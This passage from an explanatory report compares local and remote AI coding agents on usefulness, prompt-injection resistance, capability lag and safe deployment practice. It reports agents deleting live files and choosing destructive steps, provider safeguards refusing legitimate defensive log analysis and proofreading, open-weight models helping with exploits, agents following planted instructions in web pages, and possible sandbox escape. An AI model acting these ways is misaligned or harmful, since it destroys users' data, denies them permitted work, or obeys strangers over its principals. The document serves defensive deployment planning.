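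Raschka tested slightly older models, including Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, making it faster than its size suggests. It used up to about 30 GB of memory with long prompts and generated around 40 tokens per second on a Mac Mini. It and a similar model, Cohere's North Mini Code, each solved four of five small agent tasks in Qwen-Code and all five in Claude Code.

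Raschka also tested whether the models chose a sensible next step, without letting them carry it out. Qwen3.6 passed three of five questions, North Mini Code one, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B none. On two questions, both North Mini Code and Gemma requested a file edit when the test expected only an answer. In a harness that allowed edits, those requests could have changed a file unnecessarily. Five questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that a model can complete most small tasks and still choose its actions poorly.

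Another small test found no difference in correctness. The blog The New Guard gave a broken Python project to four local models of about 30 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six repaired it. A local model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, was the fastest at 32 seconds, while Sonnet took 113. However, the local models ran in a different harness from the remote ones, and success on a job that every model can do is weak evidence of how they would handle harder work. Augmented Mind's *Building a Reliable Local Coding Agent with Qwen 3.6* describes the difficulty of relying on a local model every day. Its writer stopped expecting perfect code in one attempt and built a process around several tools.

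Software companies now treat local coding agents as ordinary products. Microsoft's Foundry Local can run them on developers' own hardware, as Meswani announced in November in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (2026). Microsoft has also released a local version of its MAI-Code-1.1-Flash coding model, but recommends more than 120 GB of memory. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、ローカル実行できるコーディングAIを公開* (2026), the Surface laptop that meets this recommendation starts at $5,899, and Microsoft expects users to turn to cloud models for harder work.

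### The missing safety comparison

No published study appears to have compared how often a laptop-sized model and a leading remote model damage files, overreach or follow planted instructions in the same coding harness. The first-hand tests above measure whether local models are useful. *Experiences with local models for coding* does the same with checks that start with memory and speed and go on to tool use, correct code and longer conversations, but a model could pass all of them and still occasionally delete the wrong folder.

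Two earlier studies partly address this choice. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models in the same four harnesses, but both open-weight models are too large for an ordinary laptop. Li and colleagues included laptop-sized models in their tests of rule-breaking. The smaller gpt-oss and Qwen3.6-27B both broke rules far more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but less often than Grok 4.20. These weren't coding tasks, but the results give no reason to expect a model to behave better because it is small.

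Even a direct comparison might not apply to the copy on a user's laptop, because local users often run a compressed version that stores each parameter in fewer bits. Willison's 17 GB file uses about five bits per parameter, compared with the 16 at which developers commonly release models. Mynavi News reports Microsoft's claim that its three-bit version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash matches the full model on two coding benchmarks. Matching scores on those benchmarks wouldn't show whether a compressed model resists planted instructions as well as the full one. A useful study would test the compressed version and report what each model attempts separately from what it manages to do.

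### How long a weak model stays weak

A downloaded model doesn't become more capable by itself, but a better harness can get more out of it, and users upgrade to newer models that may be able to do things the old one couldn't. The inability argument therefore has to be checked again with every upgrade.

Several estimates compare open-weight models with older closed models of similar ability.

| Open-weight models | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
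|---|---|---|
| The best of any size | General capability index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| The best that run on one gaming graphics card | General benchmarks, up to August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The general index comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag on a different index, where GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model was still well ahead of both models.

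The cyber estimates come from AISI. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether an agent that stalled lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long plan.

Most of these figures describe models that few people can run at home. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and that Meta suggests running it on two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Some companies can afford such equipment. Models this large are not evidence that a small model is safe because it is weak.

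Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, gpt-oss-20B scored 62% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had 11 months before. GPT-5, which came out in the same week as gpt-oss, scored 85%. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

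That estimate is now more than a year old, and small models have since improved quickly. Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, the previous version, according to a comment in anana_'s thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. Willison (2026) notes that this is one point below the score of GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at a conference, Osman (2026) had forecast that a model running on a single gaming card would reach GLM-5.2's level in roughly 18 months.

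The index score probably overstates what a laptop user gets. Another comment in the thread suggests that Qwen's score came from the maximum reasoning setting, which would be very slow at home. Even so, a user who chose a small model in 2025 because it couldn't do much may now be running a small model that can do a lot.

Sometimes a small improvement removes a limit that users hadn't noticed. The start-up Recursive retrained its 24 GB model, Flint, to format its tool requests correctly. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* cites the company's own figures, in which the share of tasks Flint completed in Claude Code rose from 67% to 93.5%. A badly formatted request might have stopped the older version if it had tried to delete the wrong folder.

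Dangerous cyber skills may take longer than other capabilities to reach models that run on a laptop. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated company network in April 2026. If Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months applied, a model on a gaming card could do the same between October 2026 and April 2027. But Epoch didn't measure cyberattacks, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

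### When safeguards blocked the defenders

Provider safeguards can also block legitimate work. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading models through commercial services. The requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

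The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials mentioned in it also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

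Willison is more critical, arguing in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) that restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe, because attackers can use models without those restrictions. Claude Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread his article about the attack, and its software switched him to a less capable model.

A lack of restrictions also helps attackers. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 assisted with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. Hugging Face's experience is a good reason for a security team to have a self-hosted model, but the company used one of the largest open-weight models, and used it to analyse logs. Its experience doesn't show that a 27-billion-parameter model could have done the same work, or that any self-hosted model should be given more freedom to change systems.

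### Three jobs

The right choice depends on the job. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three common ones, and the reasons follow.

| Job | Model | What the agent can reach | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring in a disposable container | Small local for modest or confidential work, large remote for harder work | A copy of the project, with no credentials and no internet beyond the model connection | Before the changes enter the real project |
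| Reading unfamiliar web pages and packages | Large remote, with good prompt injection results | A container with no secrets or private code, and a short list of sites | Before any result leaves the container |
| Changing a live system | The most reliable model that the data rules allow | Read-only access first, then credentials for one change without deletion rights | Before every change |

### Refactoring in a disposable container

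Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. If the agent refactors a copy and the original is backed up elsewhere, the worst likely result is a ruined copy and some wasted time, so either model can work unattended.

A local model has an advantage here because the user can cut the container off from the internet completely. The container needs only a connection to the program running the model, which can be on the same computer or on another machine nearby, as in one of Raschka's setups. With a remote model, the container must connect to the provider, and the agent sends everything it reads over that connection. Speed also matters less if the job can run overnight.

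The first-hand tests support using a local model for small, well-tested changes. They provide much less evidence about a refactoring that touches hundreds of files, where an early wrong assumption can spread through the whole project. A stronger model is probably worth using for that if the user can share the code with a provider. It might also be better at escaping its sandbox, but an escape would expose little if the user keeps valuable credentials off the host machine.

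With either model, the remaining danger is that the user copies a subtle bug into the real project. The container can't prevent this, so the time saved on approvals is better spent on tests and reading the final changes. If the project has no tests, the user can have the agent write some first and check that they pass on the original code.

### Reading unfamiliar web pages and packages

This job exposes the agent to text from strangers, so resistance to instructions planted in it matters most. Some large remote models have strong published results on this, but few published results exist for laptop-sized models.

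Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages, ten of which contain planted instructions. Suppose also that a large remote model follows 2% of such instructions and a small local model follows 30%.

| | Expected hijackings | Loss with a $10,000 key in reach | Loss with only a $100 copy in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model | 0.2 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Local model | 3 | $30,000 | $300 |

The better model cuts the expected loss by a factor of 15, and removing the key cuts it by a factor of 100. Someone who uses the remote model but leaves the key in place therefore loses more on average than someone who uses the local model and removes it. Users should do both, because neither the model's resistance nor the container is perfect.

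Packages need extra care because installing one can run its code immediately, and malicious code can then do harm even if the model hasn't been deceived. Packages should be installed only in the container, and Raschka recommends treating any untrusted repository as hostile.

A user who can't send private code to a provider could divide the work between two agents. A remote agent, running in a container without the private code, reads the web and writes a short report. A person checks the report for planted instructions, then passes it to a local agent that has the code but no internet access. Neither agent then has both the private code and a way to send it out, though nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against the alternatives.

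### Changing a live system with credentials

Neither model should do this unattended. As in the PocketOS accident, weakness offers little protection once the agent has a key that allows deletion.

The stronger model has better judgement. In Anthropic's replayed sessions, Mythos Preview chose a destructive step about half as often as Opus 4.6, but still far too often to be trusted with commands that could delete customer data. No comparable figures exist for models small enough to run on a laptop. A strong model is also better at combining credentials it finds while working, so the machine should hold only the credentials the job needs.

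A safer procedure starts with read-only credentials. The agent examines the live system, writes the change, tests it on a separate copy and lists everything the change will alter or delete. The agent receives a short-lived credential for that change alone only after a person has compared the list with the request and approved the change. The list matters because a script can look sensible and still reach the wrong files, as the one that deleted 48,218 live files did.

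Even read-only access can expose customer records to a remote provider. If the company's rules forbid that, a large open-weight model on its own servers, like the one Hugging Face used, is probably better than a laptop model, provided someone has tested it on similar work. If the company can't limit a credential to what the change requires, the agent can write the script and a person can run it after checking that a recent backup can be restored.
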